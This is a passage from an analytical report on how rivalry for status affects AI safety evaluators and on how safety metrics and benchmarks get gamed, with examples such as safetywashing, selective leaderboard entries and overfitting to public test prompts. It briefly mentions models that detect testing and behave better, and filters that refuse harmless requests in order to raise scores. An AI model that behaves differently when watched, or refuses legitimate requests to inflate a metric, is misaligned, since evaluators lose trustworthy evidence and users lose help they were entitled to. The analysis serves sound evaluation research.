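Someone gets the title in any case, so the contest is worthwhile only if the 75 hours of work produce safety worth more than 75 hours of staff time. Suppose the first 40 hours of extra testing find most of the flaws and are worth two hours of staff time each, while each later hour is worth only a quarter of an hour. The testing is then worth 88.75 hours, a net gain of 13.75 hours. Stopping after 40 hours would have given a net gain of 40 hours. The evaluators continue because the value of the title determines how long they work, even if there are few flaws left to find.

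### How many ranks to create

A company can also influence the contest by choosing the number of ranks. In Moldovanu and colleagues' model, people differ in ability, and each knows only their own. Somebody of ability *a* needs effort *e*/*a* to produce output *e*, so less able people must work harder for the same output. The company sorts everyone into ranks by output and wants to maximize total output.

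The best arrangement always has one person alone at the top. If outstanding talent is rare, the company should put everyone else in a single group below. If talent is more plentiful, it should give each person a separate rank, though two ranks would still achieve at least half as much.

Take four people whose abilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The model then implies these averages:

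| Arrangement | Total output | Total cost to staff |
|---|---|---|
| One winner, three others | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Two above, two below | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| Four separate ranks | 4.0 | 6.0 |

Four ranks produce the most work, but they also take twice as much effort from staff as a single winner does. Replacing the single winner with a full ranking adds 1.6 units of output and takes 3 more units of effort, so each added unit of output has to be worth nearly two units of effort to justify the change. Moldovanu and colleagues set out to maximise output and did not subtract this effort. Since gains and losses in status add up to zero, the staff as a group gain nothing from the contest to offset their effort.

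The advice also depends on how much luck matters. *Status classification by lottery contests* analyses contests like the one between the four evaluators, where more work improves a person's chances but does not guarantee a win. In these contests, total effort is highest when more people are placed in the higher ranks than in the lower ones. Searching for flaws involves a lot of luck, because some models have few to find. A company that wants more effort from its evaluators might therefore do better to honour most of them than to honour only one.

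### Working harder and taking more risks

Some of the best evidence that honouring one person can push others too far comes from German fighter pilots in the Second World War. The armed forces' daily bulletin, carried on radio and in newspapers, occasionally named a soldier for an exceptional feat, such as shooting down a 150th aircraft. *Killer Incentives* (Ager, Bursztyn and colleagues, 2022) uses records of 5,081 pilots to test how a mention affected the honoured pilot's former squadron mates, who by then were serving elsewhere. Because they no longer flew together, shared conditions such as good weather or a weak enemy were less likely to explain the results.

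In ordinary months, these pilots shot down an average of 0.7 aircraft each, and 2.7 per cent of them died. In the month when the bulletin named their old comrade, they shot down 1.4 aircraft each and 4.1 per cent died. Ager and colleagues found no similar change among the former comrades of pilots who had done about as well as the honoured ones but never received a mention.

After a mention, the best fifth of pilots shot down about one more aircraft a month, with no statistically significant rise in losses. The other four fifths gained only about 0.2 of an aircraft, while their monthly risk of death, capture or disabling injury rose to more than 2.5 times its previous level. Flight logs, which survive for only a few pilots, suggest that they flew more combat missions. Their risk per aircraft shot down also rose, which suggests that they attacked in situations they would previously have avoided.

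Rivalry could also keep good pilots from flying. Werner Mölders and Adolf Galland had the same number of victories when Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, called Mölders to Berlin for three days of meetings. Mölders agreed to go only if Galland was grounded for those three days too, and Göring consented.

Ager and colleagues cannot say whether the air force gained or lost overall, because that depends on factors such as the cost of training replacements. AI evaluators have fewer chances to be reckless than pilots did, because they usually work in teams, whereas a pilot decided alone whether to continue an attack. But safety researchers often move between companies, so they too have former colleagues to compare themselves with. An award at one company could lead a former colleague at another to publish a striking result before checking it properly.

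Law firms offer a comparison from office life. Junior lawyers, called associates, compete for a few well-paid partnerships, and those who fail generally have to leave. *Rat Race Redux* (Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor, 1996) studied two large firms and concluded that associates there worked inefficiently long hours. Partners share the firm's income, so they want to promote only people who will keep working hard, and they use the hours that associates bill to clients as a sign of this.

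Suppose that partners want colleagues who are happy to work 50 hours a week, and promote anyone who works that much. An associate who would rather work 40 can put up with 50 for a few years to win a partnership. The partners may then have to demand 65 hours before the less keen associates give up. Associates who are happy with 50 hours then have to work 15 more than they want, to show that they are not pretending.

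Employers also use hours to judge the quality of work, which is harder to see. Bleakley (1997) reports in *Observations* that the law partners in the study said the quality of an associate's work mattered most, but about a third considered long hours a very important sign of quality. Associates believed that hours were the most important factor in promotion.

Above the Law's *A Question for Biglaw Associates* (2007) describes a survey in which most respondents said they would accept a pay cut proportional to a cut in their workload. People don't always do what they tell a survey they would, and some may have preferred free time to money. But partners and consultants mostly dismissed the idea of firms where people worked and earned less, and an associate who is the only one to ask for shorter hours risks looking uncommitted. Bloomberg Law's *Associates Feel Market Swings as Partners' Paydays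 Soar* (2026) reports that lawyers are more satisfied with their jobs than in 2021, but that burnout and pressure to bill hours remain high, especially among the less experienced.

### Giving up and sabotaging others

Ranking people can also make them work less. For Ashraf, Bandiera and Lee (2014), in *Awards unbundled*, the setting was a one-year course in Zambia for 314 community health workers. After each exam, every trainee received a letter with their score and how much they had improved. The researchers divided the trainees into five classes and varied what else the letters contained:

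| Class | Added to the letter | Exam results compared with the first class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | – |
| 2 | The trainee's own rank | 0.31 standard deviations lower |
| 3 | Own rank and the names of the top four | 0.38 lower |
| 4 | As in class 3, and the health ministry congratulated the top four | About the same |
| 5 | As in class 3, and a newsletter sent to trainees' home communities profiled one of the top four | About the same |

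A fall of 0.38 standard deviations would move an average trainee to about the 35th percentile. Awards motivated people, but only enough to offset the harm from the ranks that came with them.

The ranked trainees did worse from the first exam, before anyone had been told their rank, so they can't have been reacting to a low rank. Ashraf and colleagues suggest that they held back to avoid finding out how they compared with others, since a low rank means less to someone who hasn't really tried. Scores fell most among the weakest trainees, and the best showed no effect. In health work, the effect on the weakest matters more than the average effect, because one badly trained worker can harm a patient.

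Each version of the letter went to only one class, so an unusually good or bad class could have influenced the results. The teachers moved from class to class, which reduces that problem but doesn't remove it. AI researchers have already succeeded in many competitions, so they may be more like the trainees at the top. But somebody who was the best student at university may find it especially painful to rank 30th out of 40 at an AI company.

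Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2013), in *The Dark Side of Competition for Status*, found that showing people their rank increased their effort on a simpler task. They put 585 French students in groups of three and paid them a fixed amount to decode numbers into letters. Students could not earn more by working harder, and they could read magazines instead. Those who saw only their own results decoded an average of 23.2 items per round, while those who also saw their rank in the group decoded 28.8.

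In another version, students could pay five cents to remove one item from somebody else's score. Some did, although a better rank brought them no money. The average fell to 25.1 items, so most of the benefit of ranking disappeared. Sabotage directly removed only about 0.4 of an item per person. Nearly 90 per cent of the loss came from students decoding less, and even those who never sabotaged anyone and had not been victims in that round worked less. Charness and colleagues think people were unwilling to make an effort in such a hostile setting.

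Letting students cheat by buying extra items for their own score did less harm. They actually decoded an average of 28.1 items, about the same as with honest rankings.

The decoding task took two minutes and revealed little about anyone's talents, so students could enjoy the competition with little fear of losing. The Zambian trainees were preparing for a career, and a low rank might have led them to think they were not suited to it. Safety researchers are more like the trainees in this respect. They can also hurt a rival more subtly than by deleting points, for example by writing a harsh review or responding slowly to a request for data.

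### What could happen at AI companies

None of these studies involved AI companies, so applying them there requires some inference. The argument for expecting burnout depends on safety work being similar to legal work. When an evaluator finds no flaws, a manager learns little about the evaluator's ability but can easily see how late the evaluator works. If managers treat long hours as a sign of commitment, evaluators have the same reason as legal associates to work longer than is useful, and may miss flaws because they are tired.

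Competition for credit could also lead people to duplicate each other's tests. Suppose four evaluators look for the same famous type of flaw, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of finding it, and one of those who succeed gets all the credit. The first evaluator raises the chance that somebody finds the flaw from zero to 50 per cent. The fourth raises it only from 87.5 to about 94 per cent, but still has about a 23 per cent chance of getting the credit. The fourth evaluator might have found more by testing something that nobody else was looking at. Some repetition is useful because it shows whether a result is reliable, but these evaluators would be repeating the test for the credit, not because anyone doubted the result.

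They may also keep useful methods to themselves. Suppose one of the four competing for the title invents a tool that would make the others' work 50 per cent more productive. The company would want the tool shared immediately, but sharing it with all three would cut the inventor's chance of winning from 25 to 18 per cent, if nobody changed their hours. That loss is worth 6.8 hours, more than the 6.25 hours the inventor expected to gain from the whole contest.

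Evaluators might also exaggerate their warnings. If the evaluator with the most serious finding gets the most attention, each has a reason to describe a moderate flaw as critical. Engineers would then spend time on the wrong problems and might take the next warning less seriously. The students who bought extra items show that some people will pay to look better even when it earns them nothing.

Finally, teams might compete to have the strictest safeguards. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. One team's filter stops 99 per cent of the dangerous requests and wrongly refuses one in 1,000 of the harmless ones. A rival team's filter stops 99.5 per cent but refuses one harmless request in 100. The stricter filter stops one more dangerous request every two days and refuses about 9,000 more harmless ones every day. That could be worthwhile if the dangerous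 requests are for help with a biological weapon, but probably not if they are for help picking a lock. A team that gains prestige only from the percentage of dangerous requests it stops has no reason to consider whether the extra refusals are worthwhile.

### Whether safety needs the extra effort

The extra effort may not be excessive, because companies may do too little safety work to begin with. They do not pay for all the harm their systems could cause to other people and, as in Tsoy's model, may not receive the full benefit of preventing it. A contest that makes evaluators work more than their employer would pay for could then bring the amount of testing closer to what the public needs.

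Suppose an hour of good testing is worth three hours of staff time, including the benefit to the public. The four evaluators' 75 hours of testing are then worth 225 hours of staff time, so the contest produces a net gain of 150 hours. A company that considered only its own benefit might never have paid for that testing.

This argument holds only if enough of the extra effort goes into useful work. If an hour of good testing is worth three hours of effort, at least a third of the effort has to be useful. If only a fifth of the 75 hours is good testing and the rest goes into polishing presentations and repeating other people's results, the work is worth 45 hours and the contest is wasteful. The effort must also be additional. An evaluator who stops helping colleagues to compete has only moved from one kind of safety work to another.

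An AI company can need more safety work overall without needing more of every kind. It may have plenty of people searching for striking new failures and nobody to maintain last year's tests. Extra effort on maintaining the tests could be very valuable, but prestige probably attracts people to the search for new failures, where competition would make little difference to safety.

Contests are more promising for short, well-defined tasks. If a company has a week to find flaws in a model before launch, it may need many people searching at once, and nobody has to keep up the pace for long. Contests are less promising for research that takes years, because exhausted staff may leave and take their knowledge with them. Rivalry seems most dangerous when less skilled people try to match the best, as most of the fighter pilots did.

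### Recognition without a ranking

A company could replace ranks with thresholds, so that anyone who meets a fixed standard earns the honour. Websites often do this. *Social Status and the Design of Optimal Badges* gives the example of Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. The site awards a bronze badge for editing 10 posts, a silver one for 80 and a gold one for 500.

Suppose the company with four evaluators drops the title and instead recognises anyone who completes a set of tests that takes ten extra hours. If each evaluator values this recognition at 25 hours of work, all four will do the tests, each for a net benefit worth 15 hours. Their total effort falls from 75 hours to 40, the point at which the most valuable testing ran out. Nobody loses by sharing a useful tool, because a colleague's success doesn't reduce anyone else's chances.

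Thresholds have weaknesses too. The company has to know in advance how much testing is enough, whereas a contest can draw out more work than managers would have thought to ask for. Staff also have little reason to continue once they have passed. If everyone holds the badge, it gives them no status (by Moldovanu and colleagues' measure, four people in the same rank each have a status of zero), so it would have to be valuable for another reason, such as showing that experts approve of the work.

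The evidence for thresholds is indirect. In Zambia, the ministry's letters raised results by 0.38 standard deviations compared with trainees who received ranks and the names of the top four but no award. This suggests that letters without ranks might have improved on ordinary teaching, but Ashraf and colleagues did not test that combination. Removing the limit on the number of winners may also not be enough to prevent competition for status. The pilots' bulletin had no fixed number of places, so one pilot's mention did not reduce another's chance, but pilots still reacted strongly to a former comrade's success.

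Team awards would give people a reason to help at least some colleagues. If the four evaluators competed as two pairs, and each member of the winning pair valued the honour as much as the original title, they would spend 50 hours in total instead of 75. If the two winners had to split the honour, the total would fall to 25 hours. People work less because their partner benefits from what they do. This drop in effort is an advantage if the contest was wasteful, but a drawback if the company needed the work.

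Team prizes may also shift rivalry from individuals to teams. In Charness and colleagues' experiment, students were less likely to sabotage people from their own school than those from other schools. They were also more likely to inflate their own scores when competing with schoolmates. Sharing a school is not the same as sharing an award, but team prizes at an AI company could make teams friendlier internally and less willing to help each other. An award to everyone who worked on a safe launch, including the product engineers, would avoid setting the safety team against the people whose cooperation it needs.

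A company could also **give awards less often**. The fighter pilots' losses were clearly higher for about three months after a mention, so monthly awards might keep people under constant pressure, while yearly ones would leave them time to recover. Frequent awards may also lose their effect. In Zambia, the benefit of the ministry's letters fell by more than half after the first exam, possibly because many trainees had learned they were unlikely to win. The newsletter's benefit did not fall, so repetition does not weaken every award. Neither study compared frequent awards with rare ones, and rare awards could make competition fiercer because each chance to win would matter more.

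## How safety measures are gamed

A company that honours good safety work has to decide what counts as good. Experienced people could read every report, but that takes time, so managers often look for a safety metric, a number or grade that stands for how safe something is. They might count the flaws an evaluator finds, or measure the share of attacks a model resists. Once the metric affects people's reputations, they have a reason to improve it, even in ways that do nothing for safety.

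### Goodhart's law and its four forms

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, warned that a statistical pattern will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now apply this warning, known as Goodhart's law, to any measure that becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways such a measure can fail.

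Regressional Goodhart comes from chance. If a model's test score is its true safety plus a random error, picking the highest-scoring model selects partly for safety and partly for a lucky error. When the errors vary as much between models as safety does, a model that scores 10 points above average is only about 5 points safer than average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. It says this form seems the easiest to deal with, because a statistician can estimate the errors and discount high scores accordingly.

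Extremal Goodhart occurs when people push a metric beyond the range in which it was informative. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds above their design limit. Among chatbots that refuse between 60 and 90 per cent of dangerous requests, those that refuse more are probably safer. But a developer who insists on 100 per cent may produce a chatbot that won't tell a nurse which dose of a medicine is toxic.

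In causal Goodhart, the people in charge change the metric without changing what it used to indicate. Careful teams might write long safety reports because they have more to report. If the company requires every report to be 50 pages, careless teams will also write 50 pages, and length will no longer indicate which teams are careful.

In adversarial Goodhart, people game a measure to serve their own goals. In a well-known but possibly untrue story, British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, an engineer who earns credit for every flaw they fix could leave a few easy ones in the first draft.

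A distorted metric may be useless or actively harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these the weak and strong versions of the law and prove that the difference depends on how often the metric is wrong by a very large amount. For example, an automatic grader might occasionally give a dangerous model almost full marks because it mis-scores the model's strange answers. A developer who tests three versions of a model will probably never notice this error, but one who searches thousands for the highest score may well choose a version that the grader mis-scores.

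### Work that the metric misses

Even an accurate metric can do harm if it covers only part of a job. In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. The worker shifts effort towards whichever task brings more personal benefit for an extra hour's work, so a reward for the measured task draws effort away from the others when they compete for the same time. An employer that needs both kinds of work may do best to offer a weak reward or just a fixed salary, even if it can measure one task perfectly.

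Suppose an evaluator divides their effort between running the company's standard tests (*m*), which managers can count, and looking for unexpected dangers (*u*), which they cannot. The resulting safety is

2√*m* + 2√*u*.

Because of the square roots, each extra unit of effort on a task adds less than the one before, so an even split is best. With no special recognition, the evaluator puts in 10 units of effort and divides them equally. The company then starts honouring people for the number of tests they run.

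| Recognition for tests | Measured effort | Unmeasured effort | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 8.9 |
| Mild | 7 | 4 | 9.3 |
| Strong | 11 | 1 | 8.6 |

Under strong recognition, the evaluator works 20 per cent harder and the score more than doubles, but safety falls. Mild recognition also leads the evaluator to divide effort unevenly, but safety rises because the extra effort outweighs the loss from the uneven division. With 12 units of effort in total, safety stays above its original level as long as no more than about 10.5 units go to the tests.

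Managers who see only the score cannot tell when the evaluator has shifted so much effort to measured work that safety falls. For example, going from 10 units of measured effort and 2 of unmeasured effort to 11 and 1 would lower safety from 9.2 to 8.6 but improve the score.

Holmström and Milgrom suggest dividing the tasks between different people. One group could run the standard tests and earn credit for the number completed, while another looked for new dangers on a fixed salary. The second group would no longer lose out by neglecting the tests. But they would have less to show at a promotion review, so the company would need another way to recognise them.

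Some goals would conflict even if staff had unlimited time. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that improving a model's privacy can make it less fair, and improving its safety can make it less accurate. A developer that publishes only the improved score can therefore make a model look better overall than it is.

### Laundries, oil companies and hospitals

In *Motivational Spillovers from Awards* (2016), Gubler, Larkin and Pierce studied an attendance award at one of five industrial laundries owned by the same company. Employees who arrived on time all month and had no unexcused absences were recognized at a meeting, and one of them won a $75 gift card in a draw. PsyPost's *Employee recognition programs can reduce firm-level productivity* (2016) reports that employees who responded to the award were late less often, but some used sick days to stay eligible. A worker running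 ten minutes late could keep a perfect record by taking a sick day instead. Employees who lost their eligibility for the month went back to their old habits.

The award also made people who had always been punctual less productive, apparently because they thought it unfair, and they were late more often after losing eligibility. The researchers compared the plant with the other four before and after the award began, and estimated that the award reduced daily productivity by 1.4 per cent. Most of that loss came from these workers, so the award would not have been worthwhile even if nobody had misused sick days.

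**Injury bonuses.** Many American factories reward employees for low injury rates. If a whole crew gets a bonus for a month without injuries, a worker who reports a sprained wrist loses the bonus for everyone. The US Government Accountability Office's (GAO's) *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) says that several experts linked some of these schemes to under-reporting. The office found only two studies of the effect on reporting, and neither detected an effect. A 2010 survey estimated that 22 per cent of American manufacturers had such schemes, according to ECRI's *GAO Report* (2012).

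A factory that discourages injury reporting may also get fewer inspections because, as GAO explains, the government's workplace inspectors use injury records to decide where to go. AI companies could similarly encourage underreporting by rewarding a team for a quarter without safety incidents, since its members could earn the reward either by preventing incidents or by classifying incidents as something else.

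Injury rates can mislead even when no one hides an injury. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured 180. The refinery's injury rate had been low, and the US Chemical Safety Board concluded that this had given BP a misleading picture of the danger. The rate mostly reflects common accidents such as falls and cuts, so it is little help in predicting whether a tower is about to overflow with flammable liquid.

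Five years later, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people, nine of whom worked for the rig's owner, Transocean. The company still told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety, citing statistics that included its rate of recorded incidents, and its executives received safety bonuses. After public criticism, they gave the money to a fund for the victims' families. An incident rate counts a death the same as a broken finger, so it can improve in the same year as a disaster.

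AI companies face a similar difficulty with catastrophic risks. They can count offensive answers every day, but may never have seen the kind of failure they worry about most. A fall in offensive answers is a real improvement, but it is weak evidence about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

**Surgeons' report cards.** In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania published the death rates of heart surgeons' bypass patients. The states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but surgeons could see signs of illness that the adjustment missed. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in those states with patients elsewhere, before and after publication. Surgeons began to operate on healthier patients. Costs rose, and sicker patients in particular had worse results.

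New York's adjusted death rate after bypass surgery fell by 41 per cent between 1989 and 1992, and some researchers credit the report cards with improving surgery. One benefit Dranove and colleagues found was that more of the sickest patients went to the hospitals best equipped to treat them. But the death rate covers only people who have the operation. If surgeons turn away the riskiest patients, the published rate can improve while heart patients as a group do worse.

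An AI evaluator whose reputation depends on how few problems appear after launch has a similar incentive to avoid the riskiest products. A company that wanted its best evaluators to test those products would have to adjust the problem counts for difficulty, but the evaluators might judge the difficulty better than the managers making the adjustment.

### Safety benchmarks that track capability

A benchmark is a standard set of scored questions or tasks. Developers use benchmarks to compare and advertise models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether models that do well on safety benchmarks are safer or just more capable. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score summarising its results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by that score and their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation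 of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
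| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, so ETHICS tracked capability at least as closely as a typical capability test did. Around half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability. A company could raise its scores on these by training a larger model and then present the higher scores as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

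Even the choice of formula can affect what a score measures. A model is calibrated if it is right about as often as its stated confidence implies. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration for which lower is better, also falls when a model answers more questions correctly. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.96, compared with only 0.20 for a formula that isolates calibration. The Brier score can still be useful for comparing two methods on the same model, but comparing the scores of different models mostly shows which is more accurate.

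The benchmark's subject still matters despite the high correlation. People are better off with a chatbot that repeats fewer misconceptions, even if the improvement came from general training. Ren and colleagues object to treating such gains as a separate achievement, since developers would have made them anyway. Greater capability also brings its own dangers, as the results on biological weapons show.

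Those models are now old, but later research has found related problems. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. Tests of the same safety concept often ranked the models differently. Some tests of ethics and bias had more in common with capability tests than with each other. But OR-Bench, which checks whether models refuse harmless requests, seemed to measure something distinct from capability.

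Desai and colleagues also found that two benchmarks were more likely to agree if they used the same scoring format than if they claimed to measure the same thing. Benchmarks that used another AI model to grade answers agreed especially closely with each other. The researchers caution that weak agreement does not prove that a test is bad, because a concept such as bias may have several largely unrelated parts.

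Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined tests for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. R-Judge, for example, gives a model records of agents' actions and asks which were unsafe. Its main score, called F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a share *p* of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets

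F1 = 2*p*/(1 + *p*).

In R-Judge, 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe, so a program that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.690 without reading any of them. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower. o3-mini correctly cleared 97 per cent of the safe records but scored only 0.702 because it missed some unsafe ones.

The choice of test also changed which models looked safest. Llama-3.1-8B came first of 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent will carry out. The same model came last on R-Judge at recognising harmless records, correctly identifying 4 per cent of them. A company that can choose from a dozen such tests can probably find one on which its model does well.

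Most benchmarks also ignore how serious or common a failure is. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81 per cent tested only for known dangers and 79 per cent relied on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm.

Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of each kind of harmful request that a model fails to refuse by how often people make such requests in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, refused 97.8 per cent of test requests about self-harm and 95.1 per cent of those involving hate or toxic language. These rates are similar, but by this measure the model would comply with about 10 harmful requests about self-harm per million queries, and about 70 involving hate.

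### Private testing and selective results

Until 2025 the most influential ranking of chatbots was probably Chatbot Arena, a website where people put the same question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million of these contests in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and found that the site had let a few large companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they chose. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

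Choosing the best-scoring of several versions gives a company an advantage even if all the versions are equally good. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 10 identical entries will beat the average by about 3 points, and the best of 27 by about 4. Real versions also differ in quality, which increases the advantage. In simulations by Singh and colleagues, choosing the best of 10 versions added around 100 points to a model's Arena rating.

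The companies with the most entries also learned more about what voters ask. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with openly available weights together received less than a third. When Singh and colleagues trained a model with increasing amounts of Arena data, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent.

Several members of the research team worked for Cohere, which had entered its own models and thought the site was showing them too rarely. Cohere therefore stood to gain from changes to the rules, though its experience also led the team to investigate.

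Chatbot Arena measures popularity, not safety, but a company could select safety results in the same way. It could run ten safety benchmarks and report the best six, or test several sets of safeguards and report the highest score for each danger. Each published figure would be true, but readers would be misled unless they knew how many results the company had left out.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

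Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a safety ranking on 1 December 2026. Unlike the AI Safety Index described earlier, which grades companies' conduct, the ranking measures whether models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones on the same subjects. The score combines results from five sets of tests, four of them public (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). The company developed the fifth, which uses common tricks for getting around a model's refusals.

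The index covers harms that almost everyone condemns, such as cyberattacks, child sexual abuse, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right answer depends more on judgement or context. It also leaves deception and flattery for later versions. A high score therefore shows that a model refused the harmful requests in these tests, not that it would behave well as an independent agent.

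Artificial Analysis scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, since a model that refused everything would come first on refusals alone. It gives refusals more weight, which could still reward too much caution. Suppose the score were a weighted average in which refusals counted for two thirds. A model that refused 90 per cent of harmful requests and answered 90 per cent of harmless ones would score 90. If the developer added a crude filter that raised refusals to 98 per cent but cut helpful answers to 80 per cent, the score would rise to 92. If the filter only looked for words common in the test questions, it would give little protection against an attacker who used different words.

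A developer could also train a model on a test's public questions. Scale AI's *Fortress* describes one of the five tests, which has more than 1,010 harmful prompts, each paired with a harmless one. Scale AI has published 500 of them. A model could learn to refuse those prompts, or others written in the same style, without getting better at recognising the danger behind them. Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave better than they do in ordinary use.

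Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' own services, but runs open models itself, without separate safety filters. A developer can therefore raise a commercial model's score by adding a filter. The filter protects customers, but the underlying model is no safer, and anyone who stole it could run it without the filter.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026), industry partners Nvidia and Microsoft helped decide what the index covers by writing the list of risks behind it. Nvidia has released a toolkit that includes this list, tests, and "targeted post-training" to correct a model's weaknesses. Developers who use the toolkit may make their models safer, but they may also become very good at handling the listed risks and neglect others, as the multitasking model predicts.

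### Deliberate gaming and honest drift

Nobody has yet documented gaming of the new index, which had been public for only four days on 5 December. The private entries on Chatbot Arena are documented, but a developer can have a good reason to test 27 versions of a model, such as finding out which one people like, and the site's rules allowed such tests. But publishing only the best result misleads readers, whatever the reason for the tests.

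It is often hard to tell whether a company intended to mislead. BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when the text does not contain the answer to a question. For comparison, it also includes ordinary questions whose answers are in the text. Ren and colleagues criticised Google DeepMind for reporting results on the ordinary questions as a sign of safety, though these results correlated with capability at 0.77. Desai and colleagues later found that overall accuracy on BBQ had more in common with reasoning tests than with other tests of bias. That accuracy figure is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model.

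A company might choose the BBQ bias benchmark because it produces flattering results, or because competitors report it and customers expect to see it. In the second case nobody has tried to deceive anyone, but the industry still ends up with a poor measure of bias.

Versions of a benchmark can share a name but differ in difficulty. HarmBench tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, which its creators disguised with 16 methods of attack. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* presents results from a version that puts the requests to the model directly. It also marks the benchmark as saturated, meaning that scores no longer separate models well. A developer could truthfully quote a high score from the easier version and still leave readers with too much confidence in its safeguards.

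Ren and colleagues describe three ways in which safetywashing arises. Companies want to look responsible, especially under public pressure. Researchers present their work as safety research to win grants. And people tend to assume that anything a safety team or a famous safety researcher publishes is about safety. Only the first two require anyone to care about appearances, and even then the researchers may believe what they write.

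New questions can reveal that a developer has fitted a model to a test. If the model refuses 98 per cent of the published prompts but only 85 per cent of new, equally difficult ones, the published score is too high. That gap does not prove cheating, because public test questions spread online and can enter training data by accident. An investigator would probably need internal messages or a witness to prove intent.

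A misleading safety score can come from an outdated benchmark or from deliberate deception. The cause makes little difference to a customer choosing a model, but it matters more for the company's reputation, because people are likely to forgive an outdated benchmark more readily than a deception. This gives the company a reason to be vague about its motives. Both problems would be easier to spot if the company published its list of tests before running them.

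### Making measures harder to game

**Hidden and changing tests.** Scale AI keeps some of its Fortress prompts private so that developers cannot train their models on them. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI security, broke known attacks into their basic parts and built a program to recombine them in a vast number of ways, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Memorising a fixed list of attacks would help developers little on such a test, though they could still prepare for the techniques it uses.

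Hidden tests do not stay completely hidden when the tester uses a company's own service, because the company receives the questions and could keep them. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to notice bad questions or a biased grader. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses these risks when private organisations such as Scale AI run the tests. Scale AI also sells training data to AI developers, so its customers include companies whose models it ranks. Testers could make outside checks easier by publishing each set of questions once they have replaced it.

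**Outside testers.** An independent tester can stop a company from choosing its own best result, but only if the rules are the same for everyone. Chatbot Arena was independent of the companies it ranked but gave some of them privileges. Singh and colleagues proposed that it publish every score permanently and limit each company to a stated number of private versions at a time, such as three. They also wanted it to show models to voters more fairly, retire open and commercial models at equal rates, and announce which models it removed.

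Using more than one test reduces the effect of chance. In the earlier example of regressional Goodhart, only half of a model's lead on one test was real. If five tests have independent errors of the same size, about five sixths of a lead in their average score is real. The benefit is smaller if the tests share a weakness, such as the same AI grader. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found that 28 of 40 agent benchmarks used rule-based scoring and 34 ran in artificial environments, so a model could do well on many of them for the same wrong reason.

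An average can also hide a serious failure. The Center for AI Safety's Risk Index averages six tests of dangerous behaviour (*AI Safety Newsletter #66*). On a similar index where higher scores are safer, a model that scored 95 on five tests and 20 on the sixth would average 82.5 and rank above a model that scored 80 on all six. Requiring a minimum score on each test would prevent this, as would publishing the results separately. The security company Gray Swan published separate results in a tracker in December 2026, and *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that different models led different tests.

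After the Texas City refinery explosion, the American Petroleum Institute published a standard in 2010 for counting leaks and other warning signs of a major accident, so that companies would no longer depend on injury rates alone. AI companies could likewise count how often one safeguard failed and another caught the problem.

**Expert judgement.** An expert can notice that an evaluator has neglected something the metric leaves out, or that a high score came from an easy version of a test. Staff also find it harder to tailor their work to a standard that has no formula. But experts are expensive, and they may be impressed by a well-known name or a polished presentation. A company could use automatic scores for most work and have experts read a random sample in full. If evaluators did not know which reports would be sampled, they would have a reason to do all of them properly.

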